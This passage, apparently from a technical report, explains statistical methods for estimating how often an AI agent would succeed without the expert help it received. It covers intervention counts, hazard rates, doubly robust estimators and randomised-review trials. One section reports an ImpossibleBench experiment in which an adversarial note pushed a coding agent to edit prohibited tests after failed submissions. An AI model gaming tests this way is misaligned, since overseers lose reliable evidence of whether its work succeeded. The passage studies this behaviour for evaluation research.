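Some organisations publish only the average number of interventions per run. There is a simple way to turn this into a success rate, but it needs strong assumptions. Suppose every intervention prevents one failure that would have ended the run, the expert never misses a failure, and failures occur independently at the same rates in every run. The number of interventions then follows a Poisson distribution with some mean m. The agent alone would succeed whenever that number is zero, so

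V = exp(−m).

With an average of 2.3 interventions per run, V would be 10%.

The formula fails if runs differ in difficulty. Suppose half the runs average 0.6 interventions and the other half 4.0. The overall mean is still 2.3, but V is now (exp(−0.6) + exp(−4.0))/2 = (0.55 + 0.02)/2 = 28%. Almost all the success comes from the easy half, which the overall mean doesn't show. Because the exponential curve is convex, V is always greater than exp(−m) when runs differ in difficulty.

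A log of the number of interventions in each run would show the problem, because a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, and in this example the variance is 5.2 and the mean 2.3. The log would also make the formula unnecessary. If every intervention prevents a failure that was otherwise certain, and the expert misses no failures, then V is the share of runs without interventions, whether or not the counts follow a Poisson distribution. Here that share is 28%.

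Real agents' results vary a great deal between tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) cite results for OpenAI's older GPT-4o on retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. It succeeded on a single attempt 61% of the time and on all of eight attempts 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. Khanal and colleagues also note that errors cluster within runs, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. So one run may need five corrections while several others need none, which again makes exp(−m) too low.

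Assuming that every intervention is a rescue causes a larger error in the same direction. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own Claude Code users fell from 5.4 to 3.3. With these averages, the formula gives unassisted success rates of 0.5% in August and 3.7% in December. If only 32% of the interventions were rescues, which is the share that supplied context or corrections in the wider sample, the estimates would be 18% and 35%. Interventions can even lower the success rate. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that corrections from automated critics consistently did so where agents were already doing well.

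Failures that the expert misses have the opposite effect, because untouched runs can then fail too. In the example of 100 assisted runs, 18 of the 30 untouched runs failed.

ProSoftArena allows a small check of the formula. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 3.9 interventions per task, for which the formula predicts an unassisted success rate of 2%. The measured rate was 6.7%, which would be one success in 15 tasks. An agent with a true rate of 2% would succeed at least once in 15 tasks about a quarter of the time, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the formula.

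### Constant and changing hazard rates

The same exponential appears in a well-known account of why agents fail at long tasks. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every additional half-life T:

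success rate = 2^(−t/T), where t is the human time.

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task succeeds a quarter of the time on a two-hour one. Ord found that this rule fitted data from the research organisation METR about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. The rule predicts that the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those data, the measured ratio was about 0.25 (15 minutes versus 59).

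In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for agents, and the estimate for humans was 0.37.

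The intervention formula can hold even if the hazard falls during a run. As long as the hazard follows the same course in every run, the expected number of failures is still m and the chance of none is still exp(−m). The formula fails when some runs are harder than others, and this variation in difficulty can produce the same Weibull curve as a falling hazard. Easy tasks make up most of the successes at long durations, so the combined hazard appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

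Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths can't distinguish the two explanations. If difficulty multiplies the hazard and has the same distribution at every length, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the shape parameter within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a related result from 9,374 runs by coding agents. Longer runs failed more often overall, but they failed less often once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

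Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. An overall success rate of 50% could mean that every task has a 50% chance of success, in which case two attempts at the same task both succeed 25% of the time. It could also mean that half the tasks are always solved and the rest never are, in which case both attempts succeed 50% of the time. Zhao reports that a concurrent study used repeated runs this way on METR's data and found shape parameters above one, which means the hazard rises during a task.

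Even that conclusion holds only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic, where each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, doubling a 48-step task lowered accuracy on the first 48 steps by 31.5 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

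The hazard also rose within the 48-step runs. If it had been constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would have been the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In Qwen3-8B's first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points lower than that on average. Arithmetic chains are very different from the tasks that experts supervise, and both models are small. Still, an evaluator who counts interventions on short tasks, or in the first hour of long ones, has no good reason to assume that the rate will be the same on longer tasks or in later hours.

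## Doubly robust estimates and models of the agent's prospects

Intervention counts leave out the logged history of each run before the expert stepped in. An agent that has passed most of its tests is more likely to succeed than one that has retyped the same command twelve times, and a statistical model can learn such differences. A value model v(h) predicts the chance that the agent will succeed if left alone after history h.

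### Predicting the missing outcomes

The direct method estimates V, the unassisted success rate, by averaging a value model's predictions. In the example of 100 assisted runs, V = 0.12 + 0.70q, where q is the success rate that the 70 interrupted runs would have had without help. The evaluator applies the model to each of those 70 logs, cut off just before the first intervention, and uses the average prediction as the estimate of q. If the average is 30%, the estimate of V is 33%. An error of ten percentage points in the average changes the estimate of V by seven points.

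This method uses no weights, so its estimates vary little from one sample to the next. But its bias is hard to measure, as Jiang and Li (2015) warn in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Most histories in a realistic problem never occur twice, so the model has to generalise, and we can rarely tell from the data how wrong it is.

The training data matter even more than the type of model. The model needs to learn from unassisted continuations, meaning what the agent did from a given history when nobody could help. In the earlier task with two choices, a model trained on the outcomes of all assisted runs would predict a 49% chance of success at the start and 70% after a correct first choice, while the agent's true chances alone are 25% and 50%.

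Training only on untouched runs can also bias the model. If the expert interrupts only wrong proposals, untouched runs succeed 69% of the time, and the model's predictions reflect that rate. The evaluator can avoid this by working backwards from the last decision. For that decision, they fit the model to the outcomes of runs that the expert left alone at that point. For the decision before it, they again use runs that the expert left alone at that point, including those interrupted later, but replace the outcome with the model's prediction for the next step. This recovers the true 25%, as long as the log contains the agent's proposals. *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models* (Bang and Robins, 2005) uses a similar sequence of regressions for studies in which patients drop out over time.

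### Correcting the model with weights

The evaluator can also use the flag weights to correct the model's errors. Consider a run of K decisions that the agent makes alone. Let v(h₁) be the prediction at the start, and define the last value, v(h_{K+1}), as the observed outcome Y. Then

Y = v(h₁) + Σ [v(h_{t+1}) − v(h_t)],

because everything in the sum cancels except Y and −v(h₁). Each term is the change in the agent's prospects over one step.

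In an assisted run, the evaluator multiplies each change by the running flag weight W_t. This is the product of 1/(1 − e) over the first t decisions if the expert has not yet intervened, and zero from the first intervention onwards. Averaging over runs gives the doubly robust estimate:

V ≈ average of { v(h₁) + Σ W_t [v(h_{t+1}) − v(h_t)] }.

A run that the expert interrupts at step 15 still contributes its first 14 changes, whereas plain flag weights discard it completely.

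The estimate is right on average if either the intervention probabilities or the value model is right. If the intervention probabilities are right, weighting by W_t gives each change the same average as it has when the agent works alone. The weighted sum therefore has the same average as the unweighted sum in an unassisted run. That unweighted sum equals Y, whose average is V. The value model can contain any numbers, because they cancel in the sum.

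Now suppose the value model is right and the weights are wrong. The chance of success at one step equals the average chance one step later, so a correct model's predictions do not change on average. For example, if the agent has a 50% chance now, its next action may be equally likely to raise that to 80% or lower it to 20%, and the average is still 50%. Every change in the sum therefore has an average of zero, whatever weight multiplies it, so the average of the whole estimate is v(h₁), which is V.

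The two-step example shows both kinds of protection. The "inflated" model was trained on assisted outcomes, and the wrong intervention probability is 0.2, while the true one is 0.4.

| | No value model | Correct value model | Inflated value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong weights | 14% | 25% | 33% |
| No weights (direct method) | – | 25% | 49% |

Bang and Robins trace these methods to estimators that Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao proposed in 1994 for missing data. Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins proved the double protection in 1999. Jiang and Li extended the approach to sequences of decisions in reinforcement learning and wrote the estimate as a recursion. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) rewrote it as a single sum in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. The formula above is a special case of that sum.

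When a run involves several decisions, it is hard to get even one of the two models right throughout. *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness*, which deals with patients who drop out or die, requires one of the models to be correct at every time point. The sum above also works if the intervention probabilities are correct up to some step and the value model is correct from then on. This may suit agents, whose prospects are usually clearer near the end of a run.

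The evaluator should also fit the value model on different runs from those it corrects. A flexible model can memorise its training runs and predict each outcome perfectly from the start of the run. The changes are then all zero, so the correction has no effect. Jiang and Li split the data in two, fit a model on each half, apply each model to the other half and average the results.

### What neither protection covers

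Both proofs assume sequential exchangeability. If an unrecorded cause of intervention violates it, the correction can make a good prediction worse. In the earlier example with a nearly full disk that only the expert could see, V was 50% but the flag weights gave 68%. Suppose a value model trained on separate unassisted runs correctly predicts 50% from the transcript. The weighted correction then adds 18 points, raising the estimate to the same incorrect 68%. An evaluator who suspects hidden causes and has a model from unassisted runs may get a better estimate by leaving out the correction.

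Statisticians also disagree about what happens when both models are somewhat wrong, as they usually are. In Bang and Robins's simulations of a missing-data problem with a true mean of 1, the doubly robust estimate was off by at most 0.02 on average when one model was right. When both were wrong, it was off by 0.32, about as much as an estimate using either wrong model alone. Kang and Schafer (2007) concluded that "two wrong models are not better than one" after constructing a case in which an ordinary regression beat every doubly robust method they tried.

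Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, replied that the example happened to favour regression. They repeated the simulation with the observed and missing records swapped, and all the candidate doubly robust estimators then beat regression. They conceded that when the weights vary greatly, the analyst usually cannot tell from the data which situation applies. They advised reporting how the answer changes under different models, or not estimating the mean at all.

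Extreme weights can also push the doubly robust estimate above 100%, as they can with plain flag weights. Scharfstein and colleagues' version avoids this by adding the inverse of the estimated probability as an input to the outcome model. The estimate is then an average of predicted probabilities, so it stays between 0% and 100%.

### The noise that a perfect model leaves

Even a perfect value model does not make assisted runs as informative as unassisted ones. For a constant intervention probability e, the variance of a single run's contribution is

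Σ (1 − e)^−t × s_t²,

where s_t² is the average squared change in the agent's prospects at step t when it works alone. In the two-step example, the first choice moves the chance of success from 25% to either 50% or zero, so s₁² is 0.0625. The second choice matters only if the first was right, and then moves the chance from 50% to 100% or zero, so s₂² is 0.125. The variance is

0.0625/0.6 + 0.125/0.36 = 0.451.

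The variance per run was 0.632 with plain flag weights and 0.1875 for unassisted runs. For a standard error of five percentage points, the evaluator would need about 181 assisted runs with a perfect value model, 253 assisted runs without one, or 75 unassisted runs.

The value model removes the noise from the expert's random choice of which runs to interrupt, but not the noise from the agent's own choices. After a correct first choice, even a perfect model can predict only a 50% chance of success, not the outcome of the second choice. Only untouched runs show that outcome, and each of them still has a weight of 2.78, so any chance excess of successes among them is multiplied by 2.78.

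Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased method can achieve a lower variance without further knowledge of the problem. The mixture weights described earlier reached a variance of 0.065 because they used such knowledge, namely the agent's and expert's action probabilities and the fact that a correct choice has the same consequences whoever makes it.

In longer runs, the benefit of a value model depends on when the outcome is decided, because the weights grow with each step. Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices, V is 50% and e is 0.1. With a perfect value model, the evaluator would need about 400 runs for a standard error of five percentage points, compared with 1,500 for plain flag weights and 100 for unassisted runs. If the task needs 100 correct choices and V remains 50%, a perfect model reduces the runs needed from 7.5 million to about 490,000, which is still far too many.

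A poor value model can increase the variance. With correct weights, the inflated model in the two-step example gives a variance of 0.512, still lower than with no model, but a model that always predicts success gives 1.52. Thomas and Brunskill accept some bias to reduce variance. Their method, MAGIC, blends a purely model-based estimate with a self-normalised doubly robust one to minimise the expected squared error. In their simulations, this error was often orders of magnitude lower than with earlier methods.

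Such results come from small problems with a known state. On Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, Jiang and Li's estimator beat importance sampling in all four settings. For language-model agents, the doubly robust estimates in Liu and colleagues' comparison correlated slightly negatively with the true ranking.

### When the expert always steps in

If the expert always steps in at some point, the correction vanishes exactly where the value model most needs it. In the earlier login example, the 60% of runs with a failed login have zero weight once the expert takes over, so no outcome can correct the model's prediction for them. If that prediction is g and the other 40% of runs succeed three times out of four, the doubly robust estimate is

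0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × g.

When g is 50%, the estimate is 60%. This is correct for an agent that finds another way half the time, but 30 points too high for one that never does.

The standard error can be small even when the estimate is far from the true rate. For example, a value model fitted to the successful logins might also predict 75% after a failed login. The estimate from 100 runs would then be about 75%, with a standard error of less than three points, although the two agents' true rates are 60% and 30%.

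Nearly missing support has the same effect in small samples. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this result for evaluating language models. The correction is at most the average weight times the model's largest error, so when nearly all the weights in a sample are close to zero, the estimate is close to the uncorrected prediction. In the rare samples that contain a large weight, the correction is very large, so the method is usually biased and occasionally very noisy.

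### How well success can be predicted

How useful these methods are depends on how well a model can predict an agent's success partway through a run. The simplest approach is to ask a language model. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A second copy of the agent's model looked at the run a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through and estimated the chance of success. It could read the files but not run the tests.

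The table includes AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | True success rate | Average forecast at 25%, 50%, 75% of the run | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
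| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

With GPT-5.2-Codex's halfway forecasts, the direct method would estimate the model's success rate at 63% instead of 35%. Claude's average forecast started above the true rate and fell below it, but its forecasts fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may forecast better.

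Rescaling forecasts can correct their average. For GPT's forecasts on finished work, a simple rescaling fitted to the true outcomes reduced the average calibration error (the gap between forecasts and actual success rates) from 42 points to one. But if forecasts barely distinguish successes from failures, rescaling can't fix that. It also requires a set of unassisted outcomes, whose average is already an estimate of V.

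Correcting the value model's overall average isn't enough for assisted runs, because the direct method depends on the model's average over the runs the expert interrupted. Suppose the model predicts a 27% chance of success for every run, which is correct overall, but the runs the expert interrupts have a true chance of 10%. In the example of 100 assisted runs, V would be 31% instead of 19%. The model's predictions therefore have to account for whatever made the expert step in.

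For a single task, that means telling a good attempt from a bad one. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tested this separately from the easier problem of telling easy tasks from hard ones. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to give a confidence figure with every action, and rewarded the model for matching that figure to the run's final outcome.

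On recorded runs, AUROC rose from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three text environments. But a formula that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86, probably because failing runs tend to be longer. When the agent trained on its own live runs in ALFWorld, AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mainly because it got better at recognising hard tasks. Between attempts at the same task, AUROC did not improve significantly. It was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. In TextWorld, this same-task AUROC over the first three steps did improve, by 0.07.

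A separate model that learns from finished runs of the same task does much better. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) convert each action and observation into a vector that represents its meaning. Their model, Precog-RM, compares a new run with labelled successes and failures on the same task. They tested it on runs by three language models, using only tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. With about 33 labelled runs per task, its AUROC for complete runs was 0.93 to 0.95 on customer-service tasks, 0.87 to 0.92 on function-calling tasks and 0.78 to 0.87 on medical diagnosis.

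Predicting from partial runs was harder. Gill and colleagues let a version of the model stop a run once it was at least 90% confident of either outcome. It stopped 45% of customer-service runs, and 84% of those predictions were correct. For function calling, it stopped 37% of runs, and 90% of those predictions were correct. With an 80% threshold, accuracy fell to 74% for customer service and 77% for function calling, so the model was somewhat overconfident. On medical diagnosis, its early predictions were near chance.

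Precog-RM also transferred fairly well to runs by language models it had not trained on, but on new benchmarks it did no better than an untrained version. It still needs labelled runs of each new task. Four successes and four failures were usually enough, but an agent that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 400 unassisted runs to produce four successes, and those runs already give a direct estimate of V. Labels from a stronger agent may help. In one experiment, Gill and colleagues used labelled runs by an 80-billion-parameter model to predict the outcomes of an 8-billion-parameter model's runs during its training. Using these predictions to stop runs early reduced computation by 47%, and the trained agent succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 35% after normal training.

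### Correcting predictions without likelihood ratios

OTROPE, Xiang and colleagues' method, keeps the doubly robust structure but replaces the probability ratios. It addresses a common problem in evaluating chatbots, where the evaluator has a newer model's answers and wants to know how good they are, but people have graded only an older model's answers.

Other language models first grade all the answers, old and new. The average of their grades for the new answers is the direct estimate. The human grades for the old answers show how far off the automatic grades are, and OTROPE adds a weighted average of these errors to the direct estimate. It chooses the weights by optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. It represents each answer as a point in a space where similar meanings are close together, and old answers near many new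 ones get large weights. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so a single answer can't make the estimate arbitrarily large.

Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred a model's answer to a rival's. With automatic grades from a weighted combination of small models, its average error was 4.9 percentage points for GPT-4 and 1.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A standard doubly robust estimate was off by 8.8 and 6.5 points, but its probability ratios had to be estimated because the models' token probabilities were not available. With a cruder measure of similarity based on word counts, OTROPE was better in two of four comparisons, tied in one and slightly worse in the other.

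The method requires the automatic graders' errors to change smoothly with meaning, so that similar answers have similar errors. Long agent runs could easily violate this, since two runs may differ by one character in a password and only one of them logs in. OTROPE also needs a sample of the new model's own output, which for an agent means unassisted runs. If a program can grade those runs, their success rate already estimates V. OTROPE might therefore be most useful where grading is expensive, such as for research reports that only an expert can judge. So far it covers single answers to single prompts, and Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn interactions to future work.

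## Experiments that randomise when the agent is helped

An evaluator who is still planning the runs can let a random draw decide whether the agent gets help, even if the expert still judges when help would be useful. This prevents two of the problems described so far: experts who help for unrecorded reasons, and situations in which they always help.

In the earlier disk-space example, the agent alone succeeds in 20% of runs with a nearly full disk and 80% of the others, and only the expert can see how full the disk is. Suppose the expert must ask permission to step in, and the software refuses half of the requests at random. After a refusal, the expert stays out for the rest of the run. Of 100 runs, 50 have no request, and 34 of those succeed. The software refuses 25 requests, and 8 of those runs succeed. Each refused run counts twice, because it represents both itself and a similar run in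 which the software let the expert step in. The estimate of V, the unassisted success rate, is (34 + 2 × 8)/100 = 50%. This is correct, although the log still doesn't record disk usage. Without the random refusals, the estimate from the same kind of log was 68%.

Deciding by random draw whether the expert helps guarantees sequential exchangeability, because the result does not depend on the agent's prospects. It also guarantees support, as long as the chance of no help is above zero at every point. The software must log the agent's proposal and any request for help before the draw, and the intervention probability e may depend only on what the log contains. The agent may still behave differently if it knows that help is available, so the evaluator still has to hide the expert.

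### Micro-randomised trials

*Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) proposed a design for testing the immediate effects of treatments that a phone delivers many times. The trial makes a new random assignment each time the phone might deliver a treatment, whereas an ordinary medical trial assigns each person to a treatment once, at the start.

Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, in *Micro-Randomized Trials*, illustrate the design with HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app had a 40% chance of sending a suggestion to be active, for a total of 210 randomisations per person. Each evening it also had a 50% chance of asking the person to plan the next day's activity. They calculated that 43 people would be enough to detect a small effect of the suggestions, even if people were available only half the time. So few are needed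 because the analysis also compares each person's walking after a suggestion with the same person's walking at other times. The trial had 37 participants, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*.

HeartSteps never sent suggestions to people who were driving, and its analysis excludes those moments. An evaluator estimating V can also rule out help at some points without harming the estimate. The difficulty comes from points where the evaluator cannot risk withholding help.

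### Random reviews of an agent's tool calls

Sawarni and colleagues adapted this design to AI agents. In two of their three experiments, the software recorded each tool call the agent proposed, then gave it a 50% chance of review before execution. The reviewer, another language model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it with a different one, or suggest a question or reply to the user. If the agent proposed several calls at once, a single random draw decided whether all or none of them were reviewed.

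| Benchmark | Agents | Random choice (e = 1/2) | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail (customer service for a shop) | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Review or direct execution | 2,280 per agent | Task success |
| ToolSandbox (tasks on a simulated phone) | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Review or direct execution | 3,096 per agent | Score with partial credit |
| ImpossibleBench (coding, sometimes with contradictory tests) | Qwen3.5 Flash | Adversarial or neutral note | 1,218 | Rule violation |

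The ImpossibleBench experiment randomised a harmful intervention. After a failed submission, the agent received either a neutral note or one that encouraged it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. An estimate "without intervention" therefore describes an agent that gets a neutral note after every eligible failure, which may differ from an agent that gets no note. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on security tasks, separates these cases by running each task with a helpful message, a placebo message and no message. Comparing the helpful message with the placebo measures what the information in a hint adds, but estimating V requires the runs with no message.

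### Three measures of what help does

A blip effect is how much helping at one decision changes the expected outcome, given the history up to that point. Its size depends on what happens afterwards, so Sawarni and colleagues define one version in which later help remains random, as in the experiment, and another in which there is no later help. Their third quantity, the policy gain, compares never helping with following a complete rule for when to help.

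The earlier task with two choices shows how these differ. The agent gets each choice right half the time, and the expert takes over at random with probability 0.4 and is always right. The entries below are percentage points of success, with the blips averaged over the experiment's runs:

| | Help at the first choice | Help at the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Blip, later help random | 35 | 35 |
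| Blip, no later help | 25 | 35 |
| Gain from always helping there and nowhere else | 25 | 25 |

Help at the first choice raises the success rate more if the expert may also help at the second. Help at the second choice raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points if the first choice was right and has no effect if it was wrong. In the experiment, 70% of first choices are right, so the average effect of help at the second choice is 35 points. Helping only at the second choice would raise the success rate by just 25 points, because the agent alone gets half of its first choices right.

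The evaluator can estimate the blip when later help is random by comparing outcomes between decisions randomly assigned help and decisions randomly assigned no help. Sawarni and colleagues use a doubly robust version of this comparison. However, the evaluator needs the blip when there is no later help to estimate V.

A value model can't supply these blips because it predicts how likely the agent is to fail, not whether help would prevent the failure. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction on 300 new tasks by handing some runs to a stronger model. A rule trained to choose when to hand over did so in 35% of runs and had a 45% success rate. A rule that handed over whenever the predicted risk of failure was high did so in 48% of runs and had a 37% success rate.

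### Subtracting help from the outcome

Let A_t be 1 if the agent gets help at decision t and 0 otherwise, and let b(H_t) be the blip with no later help, given the history H_t. The unassisted success rate is then

V = E[Y − Σ A_t b(H_t)].

We can see why by imagining help removed from the assisted runs one decision at a time, starting with the last. Removing help at the last decision lowers the average outcome by the average of A_t b(H_t) there. No help now follows the decision before it, so the next subtraction uses that decision's blip with no later help, and so on back to the start. In the two-step task, the assisted success rate is 49%. Help at the second choice contributes 0.4 × 35 = 14 points and help at the first contributes 0.4 × 25 = 10, which leaves V = 25%. If we instead used the first choice's blip with later help random, we would get 21%, the same error as correcting each step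 separately.

A structural nested mean model is a formula for b, usually with a few unknown coefficients, and g-estimation is a way to find them. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (Vansteelandt and Joffe, 2014) traces both to the statistician James Robins. The method works backwards. This is easiest to follow with 100 runs of the two-step task that match the expected numbers exactly.

The calculation begins with the second choice. In 70 runs the first choice was right. The expert helped with the second choice in 28 of these, and all 28 succeeded. Of the 42 without that help, 21 succeeded. The blip, which is the effect of help on the success rate, is therefore 100% − 50% = 50 points after a right first choice. After a wrong first choice it is zero, because those runs fail with or without help.

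The evaluator then subtracts 0.5 from the outcome of each of the 28 helped runs. This lowers the total from 49 successes to 35, the number expected from the 100 runs if the expert helped only with the first choice. The adjusted outcomes average 50% in the 40 runs with help at the first choice and 25% in the other 60, so the first blip is 25 points. Subtracting 0.25 from each of those 40 runs leaves 25 successes, or V = 25%.

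With longer histories, the evaluator can't compare groups this simply, because few runs share the same history. Instead, the model writes the blip as a weighted sum of features of the history, b(h) = ψ · f(h), where f(h) might record which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call failed. Define the adjusted outcome

U_t = Y − Σ b(H_j) A_j, summed over decision t and all later ones.

If the blips are right, U_t has the same average as the outcome with no help from decision t onwards. A random draw at t can't affect that average, so g-estimation chooses the coefficients ψ that make

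average of [A_t − e(H_t)] × f(H_t) × U_t = 0.

These equations are linear, and if each stage of the task has its own coefficients, the evaluator can solve them from the last stage to the first. For τ-bench Retail, Sawarni and colleagues used 24 features and four stages. The stages began when the run started, when the agent identified the customer, when it first read order or product information, and when it first changed a record. They also subtracted machine-learning predictions from the outcomes to reduce noise. Errors in those predictions don't bias the estimate, because the probabilities of the draw are known.

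In 24 of the 100 runs, the expert helped with the first choice but not the second. These runs have a flag weight of zero, but g-estimation uses them to estimate how often the agent gets the second choice right. The variance per run falls to about 0.32, compared with 0.63 for flag weights and 0.45 for a doubly robust estimate with a perfect value model. For a standard error of five percentage points, the evaluator would need about 130 assisted runs, which is still more than the 75 unassisted runs needed for the same precision.

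### What the assumed form buys

The improvement comes from assuming that help at the second choice has the same effect whether the agent or the expert made the first. If the formula allows the effect to differ between these cases, the variance returns to 0.45.

The assumption would be wrong if, as in an earlier variation of the task, the agent got the second choice right 80% of the time instead of 50% after the expert's first choice. Help at the second choice would then add 20 points to the success rate after the expert's first choice and 50 after the agent's own right choice. A formula with a single blip gives about 33 points for both. It subtracts too much from runs with help at the first choice and too little from the others, which makes the first blip too small. The estimate of V is then 28% instead of 25%. More runs would not remove the error, and the confidence interval would not reflect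 it.

A blip measured in percentage points can also push predicted success rates below zero or above 100%. A formula based on log-odds would prevent this, but Vansteelandt and Joffe explain that the evaluator could then no longer just subtract the effect of later help. The evaluator would instead need to model how the rest of each run unfolds, which g-estimation otherwise avoids.

Errors in later blips also carry over into earlier ones. Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), whose method Sawarni and colleagues adapted, derive a limit on this accumulation in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*. The limit grows polynomially with the number of decisions if a random change in treatment at one decision has little connection with later treatment, and exponentially if the connection is strong. Separate draws weaken that connection but don't remove it, because help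 can change how many tool calls the agent makes later and which tools it uses.

### What the experiments found

In τ-bench Retail, Sawarni and colleagues found that review improved GPT-5 nano's success on both lookups and changes to records. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect on lookups was close to zero, but reviewing requests for a customer's account details helped. In ToolSandbox, the estimated gain from reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls for time and calculations was 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time alone, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the experiment covered 49 overlapping groups of calls, so two or three such intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if review had no effect.

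In ImpossibleBench, the adversarial note raised the chance of a rule violation by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed submission and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when one attempt remained. The note had almost no effect when fewer than half of the tests passed, but added 5.7 points when at least 80% passed and some still failed. A model that assumes the same effect (blip) at every decision would therefore describe these runs poorly.

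Sawarni and colleagues also checked their estimated policy gains against new runs. They chose nine policies for GPT-5 nano in τ-bench Retail, each of which reviewed every call of one kind and no others. They ran the agent 456 times under each policy and compared the results with the estimates from the 2,280 randomised runs. Both methods gave positive gains for all nine policies, and their 95% intervals overlapped for every policy. For eight of the nine, the gain measured in the new runs was inside the interval from the structural nested mean model.

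This is encouraging, though a moderately biased method could pass the same test. Two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so overlap is a weak standard. Eight out of nine is about what an unbiased method should achieve. If the two methods were equally precise, each direct estimate would have an 83% chance of falling inside the model's interval, or 7.5 cases out of nine on average. But the nine estimates share the same randomised runs and baseline, so they amount to fewer than nine separate tests. If the baseline also had 456 runs, chance alone could move a directly measured gain by up to six or seven points.

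The comparison also tested gains, not V. A gain is the difference between two estimated success rates, so an error that raises both equally would cancel out. An evaluator who wants V could check the model's estimate for never intervening against the agent's actual success rate in unassisted runs.

The agents were small models, and the reviewer was a language model that checked one proposal at a time. A human expert who takes over for ten minutes may change the rest of the run in ways that a formula with a few dozen features can't describe. Sawarni and colleagues call for tests on frontier agents and harder tasks.

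### How often to help

A low intervention probability e leaves more runs without help but provides fewer examples of help. In a formula from Vansteelandt and Joffe, the variance of the estimated effect of help at a single decision is proportional to 1/[e(1 − e)], which is smallest at e = 1/2. Klasnja and colleagues also recommend equal chances of intervening and not intervening for the most statistical power. They used 40% for HeartSteps suggestions only to avoid annoying people.

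The best choice for V is different. The table shows the approximate number of runs each estimate needs for a standard error of five percentage points. The first two estimates are for V in the two-step task, and the last is for the effect of help at one decision when success is close to 50%.

| e | V, flag weights | V, g-estimation | Effect of help at one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 75 | impossible |
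| 0.1 | 98 | 87 | 1,100 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 130 | 420 |
| 0.5 | 380 | 150 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 2,500 | 310 | 630 |

An evaluator who wants only V should therefore help as little as possible. One who also wants to know where help matters might choose an e between 0.2 and 0.5. The probability can also vary with the logged history. Sawarni and colleagues got wide intervals for tools that agents rarely proposed, so it may make sense to use 1/2 for rare proposals and a lower probability for common ones.

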